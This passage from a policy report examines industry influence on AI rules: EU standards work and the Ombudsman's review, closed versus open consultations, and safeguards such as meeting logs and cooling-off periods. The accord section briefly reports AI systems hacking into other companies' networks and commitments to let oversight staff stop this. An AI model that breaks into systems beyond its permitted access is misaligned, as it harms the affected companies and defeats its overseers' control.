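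The headcount may understate industry's advantage because participants' resources differ. White and Larsson (2025), two researchers at Lund University, point to the opportunity costs that keep civil society groups out of standards work, and argue that academics should take part much more. The EU funds some participation through grants to ANEC, ECOS, SBS and the European Trade Union Confederation. These average about €4.2 million a year in total, but cover all the groups' work on standards in every field. The Commission's own evaluation found that these groups still struggle with the length and cost of the process. An engineer whose employer pays for years of meetings can work on a clause from the first proposal to the last edit.

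Companies can also help standards committees in ways that look worse than they are. Microsoft hosted a JTC 21 plenary at its Dublin office in February 2024, and Corporate Europe Observatory asked whether this was a conflict of interest. The Commission answered that the national body chooses the venue, and that a university hosted the next plenary, in Bath. The meeting is evidence of a close working relationship, but it could have affected the standards only through what people proposed there.

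### Following a proposal into the text

To measure influence, a researcher would have to find a company's proposal and follow it through successive drafts, as others have done with public comments. This is very difficult because CEN and CENELEC do not allow working documents to be shared outside the participating organisations, and JTC 21 gives its minutes only to members.

A researcher who joins through a national body can read everything but must follow the code of conduct. When members use information that is not in the official minutes, the code forbids them to reveal another participant's identity or employer without consent. The researcher could therefore describe how a clause changed, but often could not name the company that changed it.

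The public enquiry could help with some of these problems. If the national bodies released the comments they received, a researcher could compare the enquiry draft with the final standard, much as Logeart did with Commission regulations. But the working groups meet for years before publishing a draft, so they have probably settled most of the text by then.

The public information about the drafts comes from the Commission. In February 2025, about a dozen officials reviewed every draft standard and found problems, including with how detailed the technical requirements were. The review is poor evidence of lobbying. Vague requirements would suit a company that wants room to interpret them, but committees also tend to produce them when their members must reach consensus.

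The clearest known mismatch with the Act is in ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how organisations manage their AI systems. The Commission considered using it to support the Act's requirement to run a quality management system, but ruled it out. In the standard, "risk" means risk to the organisation, while in the Act it means risk to health, safety and fundamental rights. A company that sold a discriminatory hiring tool could carefully manage its risk of lawsuits while doing little to protect applicants.

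Corporate Europe Observatory told the Commission that small firms, academics and civil society are less represented at ISO, the international standards body, than in JTC 21. The Commission did not dispute this, but replied that some international standards might suit the Act, partly because many European experts had helped write them. The Commission's evaluation of the European standards system also found that EU-funded groups have trouble contributing to international standards. JTC 21 can adopt international standards, so a choice made at ISO can reach EU law if the Commission accepts it.

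ISO's definition of risk could have emerged without any lobbying by AI companies, so it doesn't prove that the committee's membership shaped the standard. ISO published the standard in 2023, before the EU had adopted the AI Act, and its management standards in other fields also treat risk from the organisation's point of view.

### The complaint to the Ombudsman

CEN and CENELEC are private bodies, so the Ombudsman cannot investigate them. Corporate Europe Observatory therefore complained that the Commission had failed to supervise them properly (case 1974/2025/MIK). The complaint relied on two rulings of the EU's Court of Justice. In 2016 the court held that the Commission must monitor the drafting of harmonised standards in detail. In 2024 it held that there was an overriding public interest in access to finished standards because they form part of EU law.

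The campaigners argued that people who write part of the law should work in the open. They wanted the Commission to publish the minutes, working documents and experts' affiliations, make consultants disclose their clients, and ensure a better balance of interests, along the lines of the rules for its own expert groups.

Anjinho opened an inquiry in September 2025 and sent the Commission 13 questions. The first was about the Commission's January 2025 statement to the campaigners that it was not responsible for the content of the standards or for how the standards bodies produced them. She thought this was hard to reconcile with the case law.

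The Commission's reply of February 2026 was more careful and accepted a duty to monitor the drafting and assess the result. Seven officials follow JTC 21 as observers, without voting or drafting. The department in charge had told the campaigners that it held no documents showing the experts' affiliations, and the Commission repeated this in its reply. It also declined to copy its expert-group rules for the committee, arguing that a ban on conflicts of interest would exclude the AI providers whose expertise the committee needs.

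The Commission argued that the 2024 ruling does not extend to drafts or minutes, because a standard becomes part of EU law only when the Official Journal cites it. It added that releasing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. Its reading of the ruling may be right, but under that reading the public gains its right of access only after the committee has made its choices.

The Commission relies heavily on its review of finished standards, and the rejection of ISO/IEC 42001 is good evidence that it will turn down a standard that conflicts with the Act. The review is less effective against company influence over choices the Act leaves open. Suppose a standard could lawfully allow a gap of either 5 or 10 percentage points between the error rates for men and women, and company experts persuaded the committee to choose 10. The Commission says it may not interfere with technical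 content that fits the legislation, so it would have to accept either number.

In April 2026 Anjinho wrote again, in *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*. She was satisfied that the Commission had clarified its own role, but she still had concerns about transparency. The court had not decided whether the public interest also required access to minutes and lists of participants, and she asked what legal means the Commission had to demand more openness.

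The Ombudsman decided the complaint on 25 November 2026. According to the official summary, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she found no maladministration. She concluded that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, that its review of their standards was meaningful, and that it was working to include more of civil society. She still encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies for more transparent procedures and suggested ways to do so. Her office announced the outcome under the headline *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), which could suggest that the complaint had succeeded.

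The decision found that the Commission did not fail in its duties as a supervisor, but it does not show how much of the text companies wrote. The finding about the review also concerns a procedure with a short record, since by February 2026 the Commission had not yet cited any standard written for the Act. The Ombudsman's suggestions cannot bind the Commission, which regards the standards bodies' rules of procedure as those bodies' internal matter.

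In October 2026 the Commission proposed a new regulation on standardisation that could go further. *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* (Adach, 2026) describes it as including new transparency and inclusiveness requirements. The proposal also aims to cut the average time to produce a standard from six years to four, according to *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (The Brussels Times, 2026). ANEC warns that faster procedures must not reduce inclusiveness and transparency. Tighter deadlines could be harder for groups with one expert covering several working groups than for a company with four experts who can divide the work.

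## Case comparisons of closed and open consultation

The standards committee JTC 21 works in private, and the Commission has defended part of that secrecy. Some officials hold whole consultations in private. In a closed consultation, officials choose who takes part and publish little or no record. In an open consultation, anyone may respond to a published text or question, and officials normally publish the responses.

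The main argument for closed talks is that people speak more openly in them. A developer may tell officials about a weakness in its model that it would never describe in a published comment, because rivals or attackers could use the information. Officials may also think aloud more freely when no reporter is listening. A small meeting can also agree on a text in an afternoon, whereas an open process has to give people weeks to read and reply.

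Supporters of open consultation answer that it lets others correct a company's claims. A laboratory that has run a safety test in two weeks can rebut a developer who says the test would take six months, but only if it hears the claim. Open consultation also leaves a record of who asked for what.

### The Federal Reserve's transcripts

The best evidence on candour comes from the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets US interest rates. Its staff had taped meetings since the 1970s to help them write the minutes, and members believed that only the minutes were kept. In October 1993, while a congressman was attacking the Federal Reserve's secrecy, most members learned that staff had also kept typed transcripts. The Fed soon released the old transcripts, and in 1995 it formally agreed to publish new ones after five years. From November 1993, members could assume that the public would eventually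 read transcripts of what they said.

Federal Reserve chairman Alan Greenspan had warned Congress that publication would turn the record of the policy committee's meetings into "a sterile set of bland pronouncements". Meade and Stasavage (2008), in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, tested a version of this concern and found that members became less likely to voice disagreement with the chairman. That is a loss because much of the committee's disagreement never reaches a vote. Meade (2005) found that members disagreed far more often in discussion than in their official votes, and Tsang and Yang (2023), using language software on the transcripts, also found that this "hidden dissent" was common.

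But the economy also changed during the 1990s, and members may have had less to argue about. Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018), in *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC*, addressed this by comparing members who sat in the same meetings. Newer members have more reason to care what outsiders think of them, because outsiders know less about their ability. If publication changes behaviour through concern for reputation, it should change theirs most. The study covers 149 meetings under Greenspan, from 1987 to 2006, and measures what each member talked about using a program that sorts words into topics.

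The effect depended on the part of the meeting. In the discussion of the economy, which members prepare for weeks in advance, newer members used more numbers and covered more topics once they knew the public would read the transcripts. Hansen and colleagues call this effect discipline. In the discussion of interest rates, where members react to the chairman's proposal, the same people spoke less often, covered fewer topics and used less dissenting language, which looks like conformity. Meetings as a whole became more scripted, with less back-and-forth.

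To compare the two effects, Hansen and colleagues measured how much other members went on to discuss the topics a member had raised. Newer members became more influential by this measure after 1993, especially over Greenspan. The researchers conclude that the gain from preparation was at least as large as the loss from conformity, but they did not test whether the committee set better interest rates.

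Publication could also have moved the real discussion into private conversations before the meeting. A former governor, Laurence Meyer, recalled that Greenspan used to visit each governor in the week before a meeting and explain which way he was leaning. Hansen and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with only the presidents of the regional reserve banks, who do not work in the same buildings as the chairman. The results became stronger, so private pre-meetings are an unlikely explanation for the findings, although this test doesn't measure how much the governors settled during Greenspan's visits.

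In the model in *How Transparency Kills Information Aggregation*, committee members pool what they know when outsiders see nothing or see only the votes. When outsiders also see the discussion, members stick to their initial opinions, even ones they have come to think are wrong, because a visible change of mind looks like weakness.

The Fed studies apply to AI rules less than they might seem to, because the Fed's meetings stayed closed throughout. Nobody outside could submit evidence before or after 1993, so the studies test how a record affects the people in the room, not the benefit of hearing from rivals. Those people were also officials with the same legal mandate, whereas an AI executive who meets officials represents a company with a stake in the result. The public loses something if officials stop admitting doubts, but it probably gains if an executive stops making claims that a competitor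 could refute.

### Talks by invitation in Washington

In September 2023 the Senate majority leader, Chuck Schumer, and three colleagues from both parties began a series of nine AI Insight Forums. Schumer argued that ordinary committee hearings were not enough for a subject this complicated. The guests at the first forum included Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, Sam Altman and Bill Gates, as well as union leaders, a civil rights advocate and researchers who had criticised the industry. More than 150 people took part in the series.

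The public and the press could not attend Schumer's AI forums, which drew complaints from senators as politically far apart as Elizabeth Warren and Josh Hawley. Schumer's office published the participants' written statements but no transcript. Schumer reported that everyone at the first forum raised a hand when he asked whether government should play a role in regulating AI. The question was so broad that the response is weak evidence of how candid anyone was.

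The four senators published a "roadmap" in May 2024. It asked Senate committees to consider laws on a long list of subjects, and its most precise recommendation was to raise federal spending on non-defence AI research and development to at least $32 billion a year. AI companies would welcome that money, but the figure came from a government commission that reported in 2021, two years before the forums. The commission's chairman was Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, who also attended the first forum. If industry had any influence on the figure, most of it probably came before the forums. Congress has still not passed a law regulating the most advanced models.

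The White House has used closed talks more directly to produce commitments. Its *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) reports that the president and vice president met the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI in May 2023, and that officials held a further meeting on cybersecurity at the companies' request. Commitments followed in July, and the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) lists them, including internal and external testing for biological, cyber and other risks. The commitments named subjects but set no deadlines, and those that mentioned particular models applied only to models more powerful overall than any already released.

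On 29 September 2026, President Trump hosted the heads of the leading developers at a roundtable. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, according to Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Later government statements list SpaceX in place of xAI, and most coverage calls the agreement the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company promised to:

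- monitor its models' capabilities and alignment;
- give oversight staff enough power to stop models from hacking into systems;
- accept independent audits;
- have an independent committee of its board review progress.

The White House announced no means of enforcement. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Meta's Zuckerberg called the agreement a start. According to *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (Free Press Journal, 2026), it leaves room for later federal legislation, which Trump opposes.

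The accord had no dates until officials met the six companies again on 3 December. According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, each company has until 31 December to form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls must be in place by 31 January 2027. The wording on board oversight is softer, as the companies "will aim" to have the board committee meet by the same date, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

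These deadlines are specific about timing but leave the required work loosely defined. A company could meet the commitment by hiring an auditor on 30 December because, as Stan points out, nothing fixes when the auditors must finish. The company also picks the auditor, and the standards for its controls are internal. An open consultation might have exposed these gaps, because auditors and outside evaluators could have asked what the audit covers and who sees the result, though officials might not have acted on their comments.

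### Who was pressing whom

The accord resembles what most large developers asked for in 2025, when they wanted light or voluntary federal rules, but it is not clearly a win for the industry. Anthropic also signed, though it had asked for mandatory tests in 2025. The president's own opposition to legislation could explain the voluntary text without any persuasion by the companies.

The government may even have pressured the developers, rather than the reverse. Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, an opinion article against closed-door AI policy, recounts that Trump had threatened to use the government's criminal and regulatory power against the developers if they tried to slow down. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer protection law, had opened an investigation of the industry some weeks before the roundtable. Its chairman, Andrew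 Ferguson, attended the signing and made the investigation public the next morning.

The companies did gain the accord's approval for regular meetings to agree on safety standards, which they had said antitrust law made risky. Austin calls this a soft antitrust waiver, and adds that the administration could threaten enforcement against any coordination it dislikes. That reading is plausible, but without a draft or a transcript, outsiders cannot tell whether the companies or the government asked for the clause.

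Ruberry's *Trump unveils AI task force* (2026) reports that Ferguson then became one of the leaders, alongside the director of national intelligence, of the "Super Intelligence Force", the task force that oversees the accord. Deccan Chronicle's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026) says the task force has 120 days to report on the technology's risks and opportunities, so the report is due around the start of February 2027. If the task force invites comments on a draft, researchers will for the first time have something to compare with the companies' positions.

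There is good reason to keep some of these conversations private. The December meeting also covered recent discoveries by AI companies that bear on cryptography, the codes that protect bank transfers and messages. The White House said these discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". Publishing the details of a weakness before it is fixed would help attackers. But that only justifies withholding technical details, and it is hard to see what secret the White House would reveal by publishing a draft definition of an independent auditor.

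The companies are also building a forum of their own. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reports that the three had discussed the idea before Anthropic's chief executive publicly called for developers to coordinate on testing and auditing. Austin describes the planned body, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, as modelled on the organisation through which US brokers regulate themselves. Unlike that organisation, which the SEC supervises, the AI body would have no such supervisor.

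### Open consultations and the duty to respond

California's process also began with invitations. In September 2024 Governor Newsom asked three people to prepare a report: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* names 24 outside reviewers of the draft, most of them academics and none listed with an AI developer affiliation. Others sent 60 or more submissions through a feedback form.

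The final version of June 2025 has a chapter on this feedback. It separates requests for clarification from substantive criticism and ideas for further work, then lists the changes. Although the respondents are anonymous, a critic can see whether the group considered an objection and what it did in response, which is not possible with either of the Washington processes.

The report was not binding, and it did not argue for or against any particular bill. Its principles favoured published safety information, whistleblower protection, third-party evaluation and a system for reporting incidents. SB 53, which California passed three months later, covers most of these but does not require independent audits. Legislators had worked on the subject since SB 1047, so the report deserves only part of the credit for the law.

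In *Lost in Translation*, Susan Aaronson and Michael Moreno compared three consultations that were open to everyone. They asked how each government publicised its call, who answered, and whether officials could show that they had used the answers. The paper's general conclusion is that policymakers are not listening, but the three cases differ more than that suggests.

Colombia's science ministry consulted on a roadmap for ethical and sustainable AI. It released a draft on 27 January 2024, opened comments two days later through an online form, and closed them on 6 February. Its call for comments did not include the draft, and one respondent complained that it was hard to find. Seventy-three people responded, more than half of them from academia. The ministry published the final roadmap on 12 February, six days after comments closed.

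The ministry could have read 73 responses in six days, so the timing is only weak evidence that the consultation had little effect. The final text is stronger evidence. It kept the draft's structure and content and marked no changes that came from the consultation, although it said that citizens' feedback had "improved" it. When Moreno asked, the ministry replied that its technical team had analysed the comments carefully and incorporated relevant ones. That may be true, or most respondents may have liked the draft. The ministry had also consulted academics and industry leaders beforehand, so it may already have made the main choices in conversations with no public record.

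The US case is the NTIA's 2024 request for comments on open model weights. The agency asked 9 main questions with 52 sub-questions, and most respondents answered only a few. It received 326 comments, about three quarters of them from individuals. Companies and trade associations sent 12 percent, compared with 30 percent of the published submissions in Australia. The NTIA published every comment, but its July 2024 report did not explain how the comments affected its conclusions.

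The anonymous commenters had strongly favoured open systems, and the NTIA decided against recommending immediate restrictions on open models. This outcome matched what many ordinary commenters wanted, as well as companies such as Meta that release open models. Because the agency did not link its reasons to the comments, neither group can show that it influenced the decision. The agency was not legally required to respond to the comments, because it had issued a request for information and not a proposed rule.

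Australia consulted more extensively. Its industry department published a discussion paper in June 2023 and accepted submissions for two months, receiving 510 and publishing 447. It also held a virtual town hall for 345 people and eleven smaller roundtables, three of them with ministers, for another 204. In January 2024 it published an interim response that summarized the feedback, answered some submissions individually, including one from the software company Salesforce, and announced a temporary expert group to advise on safeguards.

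Aaronson and Moreno still decline to call Australia "responsive", arguing that none of the three governments really changed policy because of comments. This seems harsh, since they also describe the expert group as a response to requests for specialised oversight. Their judgement depends on how big a change must be to count. Their criticism of the roundtables is stronger. The department did not say who attended, so that part of an otherwise open consultation is as hard to trace as a private meeting.

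A duty to respond would not by itself make officials change their minds. Love found that US agencies with this duty often answer comments at length and keep their rule. The duty would still give commenters, journalists and courts a stated reason they can test. Colombia's ministry gave no reason that anyone could check against the text.

### The cases side by side

| Case | Who took part | Draft published? | Public record | Reasons given | Result |
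|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senate AI Insight Forums, 2023 | Guests of four senators | No | Written statements, no transcript | In general terms | Advisory; precise on spending, loose on safety |
| White House accord, 2026 | Companies that the White House invited | No | Signed text, press briefing, later statement on deadlines | Only remarks to reporters | Voluntary; precise on dates, loose on content |
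| California report, 2025 | Three leads picked by the governor, invited reviewers, respondents to a form | Yes | Summary of feedback without names | Yes, with a list of changes | Advisory; eight general principles |
| US request on open model weights, 2024 | Anyone | No, only questions | All comments | Not linked to comments | Advisory report |
| Australia, 2023–24 | Anyone in writing, plus roundtables | Discussion paper | 447 of 510 submissions, no names from roundtables | Yes, for some submissions | Interim plans and a temporary expert group |
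| Colombia, 2024 | Anyone | Yes | Responses | A general statement | Advisory roadmap |

The EU's Code of Practice would fall in between, with public drafts for everyone and private workshops for model providers.

The table gives little evidence that closed talks are faster. The White House accord took a single meeting to sign, but the Insight Forums took eight months to produce an advisory document, about as long as the California report took. Colombia's open process was the quickest, taking two weeks from first comment to final text because the ministry changed so little.

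A closed process can include more than one side. The Insight Forums brought in unions and critics of the industry, while only companies signed the accord. An open process can also be lopsided, as in Colombia, where the academic share was 57.5 percent. Who takes part depends on whom officials invite and who hears about the consultation, not just on whether it is secret.

None of the six results is legally binding, so the comparison cannot show whether secrecy weakens binding rules, which companies probably fight hardest over. The accord asked six of the world's most valuable companies to accept audits, whereas Colombia's roadmap set priorities for a government ministry. A developer had far more reason to lobby on the accord than on the roadmap, whether consultation was closed or open.

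Officials also choose the format, and they may choose it for the same reasons that shape the result. The White House invited a few executives at a time of alarm about AI systems that had broken into other companies' networks, under a president who opposed new legislation. Those conditions would have been the same if it had put the accord out for public comment, and the text might well have stayed voluntary. In Australia, the consultation overlapped with an official report on "Robodebt", an automated scheme that had unlawfully claimed money back from welfare recipients. The scandal may explain part of the large response, so a simple comparison could overstate the effect of the roundtables and the town hall.

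The six cases differ in country, year, subject and stakes, and any of these differences could account for the results. The Fed research avoided much of this problem because it studied one committee doing the same job before and after the rule on publication changed without warning. If a court ordered the European standards bodies to publish JTC 21's minutes from a certain date, researchers could run a similar study for AI by comparing company experts' contributions before and after that date with those of other experts. An agency with many guidance documents to write could also choose at random which ones to put out for public comment.

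Both designs need a record from the closed period. The Fed had one only because its staff had kept transcripts that most members did not know about. JTC 21 keeps minutes, so a court could make the comparison possible years later. Historians may have to rely on guests' memories of the 29 September roundtable.

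## Evidence on safeguards: disclosure, balance and cooling-off rules

Governments' safeguards against undue influence include recording contacts with industry, publishing drafts and explaining decisions, balancing the membership of advisory committees, making former officials wait before they lobby, and supporting people who can argue with companies on equal terms. If the White House had published minutes of the 29 September roundtable, for example, outsiders could at least see which company asked for what. Researchers have studied these safeguards far less than they have studied influence itself, and almost never in AI policy.

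### Recording contacts

*Home Box Office Inc v. Federal Communications Commission* (1977) concerned a rule limiting the films and sports that pay-television companies could show. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, held that once an agency has proposed a rule, the officials working on it should refuse to discuss it privately with interested parties. If a private conversation happened anyway, the agency had to put a summary in the docket immediately so that others could respond. Earlier contacts were mostly exempt, unless the agency based its rule on what it had learned from them.

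The ruling quickly changed the advice officials received. In a memo, the EPA's general counsel (1977) warned staff that the court had raised serious questions about unpublicised contacts after a rule is proposed, and recommended "a middle course".

The same court, the D.C. Circuit, soon narrowed the principle in *Sierra Club v. Costle* (1981). The Environmental Defense Fund, a campaign group, had objected to meetings the EPA held after comments closed on a rule about pollution from coal power plants. The judges found no law that banned such meetings or required the agency to log them all. They thought contact with industry and other groups helps an agency win support and gather information. But the Clean Air Act forbids the EPA to base a rule on information outside the docket, so the agency may have to record conversations that are central to the rule.

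Two of the nine disputed meetings were missing from the docket. One was a briefing for Senate staff, which the EPA said it had forgotten to record. The other was a meeting with the president at the White House. The judges allowed that omission, although they acknowledged that undisclosed pressure from a president could change a rule without any court being able to tell.

The case also shows how a group can respond when it knows about a contact between an agency and industry. The EPA told EDF in advance about a meeting on 5 April 1979 at which the coal industry's association presented new data. EDF attended, questioned the industry's assumptions, and two weeks later sent a memo calling its claims "false". EDF still thought the final limit was too weak, but it had been able to challenge the industry's figures before the EPA decided.

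Current US practice draws on advice from the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that recommends procedures to agencies. In 2014 ACUS advised agencies to disclose every substantive conversation after proposing a rule, with participants' names and a written summary. It advised against any restrictions before the proposal, because early talks help an agency write a better one. The disclosure advice therefore does not cover the stage when companies may have the most influence. It also excludes guidance documents, even when an agency voluntarily invites comments on them, so it would not apply to a developer's call to NIST about the AI Risk Management Framework.

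White House review of regulations has its own disclosure rules. In the 1980s, critics complained that business groups were lobbying the reviewers in secret, and in 1993 President Clinton ordered officials to log their meetings with outsiders. The order also requires them to disclose the subject discussed, according to guidance from OIRA (2023). The log would cover meetings about a significant AI rule from a federal agency. Notice & Comment's *Trump Regulatory Policy* (2025) lists an order that extended the review to independent agencies, including the FTC and the FCC. The review still does not cover voluntary agreements or state laws.

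Logging did not end industry's advantage. Haeder and Yackee found that business lobbying was still associated with changes to the text in reviews from 2005 to 2011, more than a decade after logging began. They also cite congressional auditors who examined 11 rules in the early 2000s and found that in 7, at least some of the reviewers' recommendations resembled outside parties' requests. Cass Sunstein, a former head of the office, contends that the meetings do not influence its decisions, according to Brookings' *Regulatory lobbying has increased under the Trump administration*. Without comparable records from the 1980s, researchers cannot tell whether industry would have done even better in secret. Government Executive (2013) also reported on a study that found a notable portion of the log's records missing over 12 years.

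Since 1 January 2025, *Commission Decision (EU) 2024/3082* (2024) has required every European Commission manager from head of unit upwards to publish minutes of meetings with lobbyists within two weeks, including the positions that people expressed. The previous duty applied to about 400 people, according to The Good Lobby's *The European Commission increases transparency*, and Kergueno puts the number of officials added at about 1,100. According to The Good Lobby's *EU Policy Engagement Index* (2025), 329 heads of unit published meetings in the first four months, and the digital department was among the most active.

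The one clear change in lobbyists' behaviour is that more of them joined the EU's Transparency Register. Commission managers may meet only organisations on the register. *Who really has the EU's ear?* (Kergueno, 2026) reports that 4,112 organisations joined in 2025, compared with hundreds in most earlier years. The Commission logged 27,523 meetings between December 2024 and late April 2026, more than in the whole of its previous five-year term. Most of that increase probably comes from managers whose meetings were not previously published.

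Publication has not made access more even. The share of meetings involving NGOs stayed at 16 percent throughout the period. Five hundred organisations, about 3 percent of those on the register, accounted for 47 percent of the meetings.

The European Parliament widened its disclosure rules. The Good Lobby's *Who is the new EU Parliament meeting* (2025) reports that members disclosed more than 30,000 meetings in a year, a rise of 314 percent. Almost a hundred members had published none when Transparency International EU checked. Members have to publish only scheduled meetings, and Transparency International EU considers the penalties, which include reprimands, too weak.

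Under the Commission's rules, managers need not publish meetings at which an organisation answers a direct request for facts, data or expertise. The AI Office has good reason to make such requests, and an engineer who comes to explain a safety test can also argue that it is too strict. Meetings with foreign governments are exempt too, so if American diplomats had objected to the Code of Practice in person, the log would not have shown it.

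Most of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed doubted that transparency alone would curb industry influence. One thought that publishing lobbyists' meetings would help only slightly. Another thought the US laws on lobbying disclosure and foreign agents were effective because the government enforces them strictly. A meeting log probably helps most when a rival group has the staff to read it and reply, as EDF did.

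### Publishing drafts and giving reasons

Notice-and-comment rules require US agencies to publish their proposals and answer significant comments, but Love found that agencies often answer without changing the rule.

An agency can also avoid the duty. E&E News' *White House sets new deadlines for Trump's deregulatory agenda* reports that a White House memo pressed agencies to skip notice and comment when they repeal rules. The memo also cut White House review to 28 days for deregulatory actions and at most 14 for rules it calls "facially unlawful". The usual limit is 90 days, according to POGO's *Trump Administration Deregulatory Push Risks Corporate Capture*. In *New OMB Memorandum Signals Push To Accelerate Deregulatory Actions* (2025), the law firm Arnold & Porter expects that the public will find it harder to learn about changes and comment on them. Few federal AI rules exist to repeal,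 so the larger gap for AI is that the duty does not apply to requests for information, voluntary frameworks or the White House accord.

The European Commission's equivalent is a set of internal rules called Better Regulation. Before proposing a law, the Commission should normally consult the public and publish an impact assessment, which compares the options and estimates their effects. The rules allow exceptions in urgent cases.

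The Omnibus I package of February 2025 tested how far those rules bind the Commission. The package reduced companies' duties to report on sustainability and to check their supply chains for harm to people and the environment. The Commission called it urgent and skipped the impact assessment and the public consultation. It gave its departments less than 24 hours, over a weekend, to comment on the text, although even its fast-track procedure allows 48.

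Eight NGOs complained to the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, in April 2025. In November she found maladministration in Omnibus I and two other cases, which concerned farm policy and migrant smuggling. The European Ombudsman's *Decision on the European Commission’s compliance with its ‘Better Regulation’ rules* (2026) closed all three cases in June 2026. Its central criticism is that the rules never define "urgent". The Commission had cited changing political priorities as grounds for urgency in Omnibus I, geopolitical trends for the smuggling proposals and protests for the farm ones. If such reasons are enough, its leaders could call anything urgent. Officials also kept poor records of who approved the exceptions and why, and were late in publishing the papers that replaced the impact assessments.

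The Commission insisted that it had acted quickly for objective reasons, but promised to record each exception, explain it in the proposal, and publish the replacement paper within three months. In April 2026 it listed the factors that can make a proposal urgent, including "political context creating a need for urgent action", which is very close to the justification Anjinho had criticised. The Commission had also told her that the replacement papers would summarise what stakeholders had said, but it left this out of the April list.

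A three-month wait may be too long. The first part of Omnibus I, which postponed companies' deadlines, became law in April 2025, less than two months after the Commission proposed it.

Anjinho was not convinced, because the promised records seemed to cover only exceptions that departments request, and the requests in her cases had come from the Commission's leadership. In urgent cases, the Commission will consult mainly through a "call for evidence", before it has worked out its options. She closed the cases anyway and said she would monitor how the Commission applies its revised rules.

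ClientEarth's *Ombudswoman keeps heat on Commission over fast-tracked rollback agenda* (2026), a press release from one of the complainants, calls the outcome a significant victory. It also attributes to Anjinho the view that the Commission's "reality checks", a form of targeted consultation, favour big lobbies. The complainants had argued this, but in her decision she said only that it is unclear whether the checks allow balanced representation.

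The inquiry led to promises of better records, but it did not stop the package or make the Commission redo the work. The Ombudsman cannot bind the Commission. A court might go further, because EU judges have held that an institution limits its own discretion when it publishes rules for itself.

The same weakness affects AI rules. The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, which delays parts of the AI Act, without a full impact assessment. Its April plans also distinguish major laws from "targeted initiatives", which adjust a law without significantly altering its aims. Anjinho could not yet tell which requirements would apply to targeted initiatives, and the Commission could plausibly describe a delay to the AI Act as one.

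### Balancing the membership

The US Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 applies when a federal agency sets up a group that includes outsiders and asks it for collective advice. The agency must make the membership "fairly balanced" in its points of view and must normally hold open meetings and publish the group's papers.

Courts can enforce the balance requirement, but enforcement can come late. In 2020 a federal judge ruled that a presidential commission on policing had broken the Act because all its members came from law enforcement. He ordered it to stop work until it complied, but later let it publish its report with a notice about the violation, so the commission never had to include perspectives from outside law enforcement.

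Agencies can also get around the Act by asking guests for individual opinions instead of group advice, or by appointing experts as "representatives" of an interest, who do not go through the usual conflict-of-interest review. Congressional auditors criticised some agencies for the second practice in 2004. The Act does not apply to Congress, so it did not cover the Senate's AI Insight Forums. It also exempts groups made up entirely of federal officials, which would include the task force overseeing the White House accord if it has no outside members.

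The Act also does not guarantee that a committee will last. In January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the members of all its advisory committees, including the AI Safety and Security Board, whose members included the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia as well as academics and civil rights leaders. The department had created the board under a law that allows it to exempt committees from the 1972 Act. A month later, President Trump abolished several other federal committees and asked officials to suggest others to abolish.

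Since 2016 the European Commission's rules for its expert groups have required a public register, published minutes, open calls for most kinds of member, and balance as far as possible. Members who serve as independent experts must declare their interests. These rules applied to the 52-member group that wrote the Commission's 2019 AI ethics guidelines. One member, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, wrote afterwards that he had helped to draft "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow, and that industry members had pushed to remove the term. The final text used the term "critical concerns". This is one participant's account of a change in wording within a group chosen under the balance rules.

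The AI Act creates two advisory bodies with stricter terms. Its advisory forum must balance commercial and non-commercial interests and, among the commercial members, large and small firms. The Commission must consult the forum when preparing a request for harmonised standards. CEN and CENELEC, the private bodies that write those standards, are permanent members. The scientific panel of up to 60 experts can alert the AI Office to systemic risks from general-purpose models. Its members must be independent of AI providers and declare their interests publicly. No study has yet tested whether either body changes the advice officials receive.

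Strict independence shuts out some of the most expert people, as the Commission argued when it refused to apply its expert-group rules to the AI standards committee. The forum avoids this problem by admitting companies openly as companies, while the panel excludes current insiders. If both work as planned, the Commission will hear from industry and independent experts and be able to tell them apart.

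### Cooling-off periods

US law bars senior federal officials from lobbying their former agency for one year after they leave, and the most senior officials for two. Longer bans, one of them for life, apply only to matters that involve specific parties, such as a contract or a lawsuit, and so do not normally cover general regulations. A senior official who wrote a testing rule for AI models could therefore join a developer, advise it from her first day on how to get the rule weakened, and after a year ask her old agency to weaken it.

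In 2007, Congress tightened its limits on lobbying by former members and staff. Senators had to wait two years after leaving office instead of one, and senior Senate staff could not lobby anyone in the Senate for a year. *Congressional Staff and the Revolving Door* (Cain and Drutman, 2014) found that the senior staff covered by the law became somewhat less likely to register as lobbyists. This is among the better evidence that such a rule changes careers. But the study could count only people who registered, and the same law gave former staff a reason to avoid registering.

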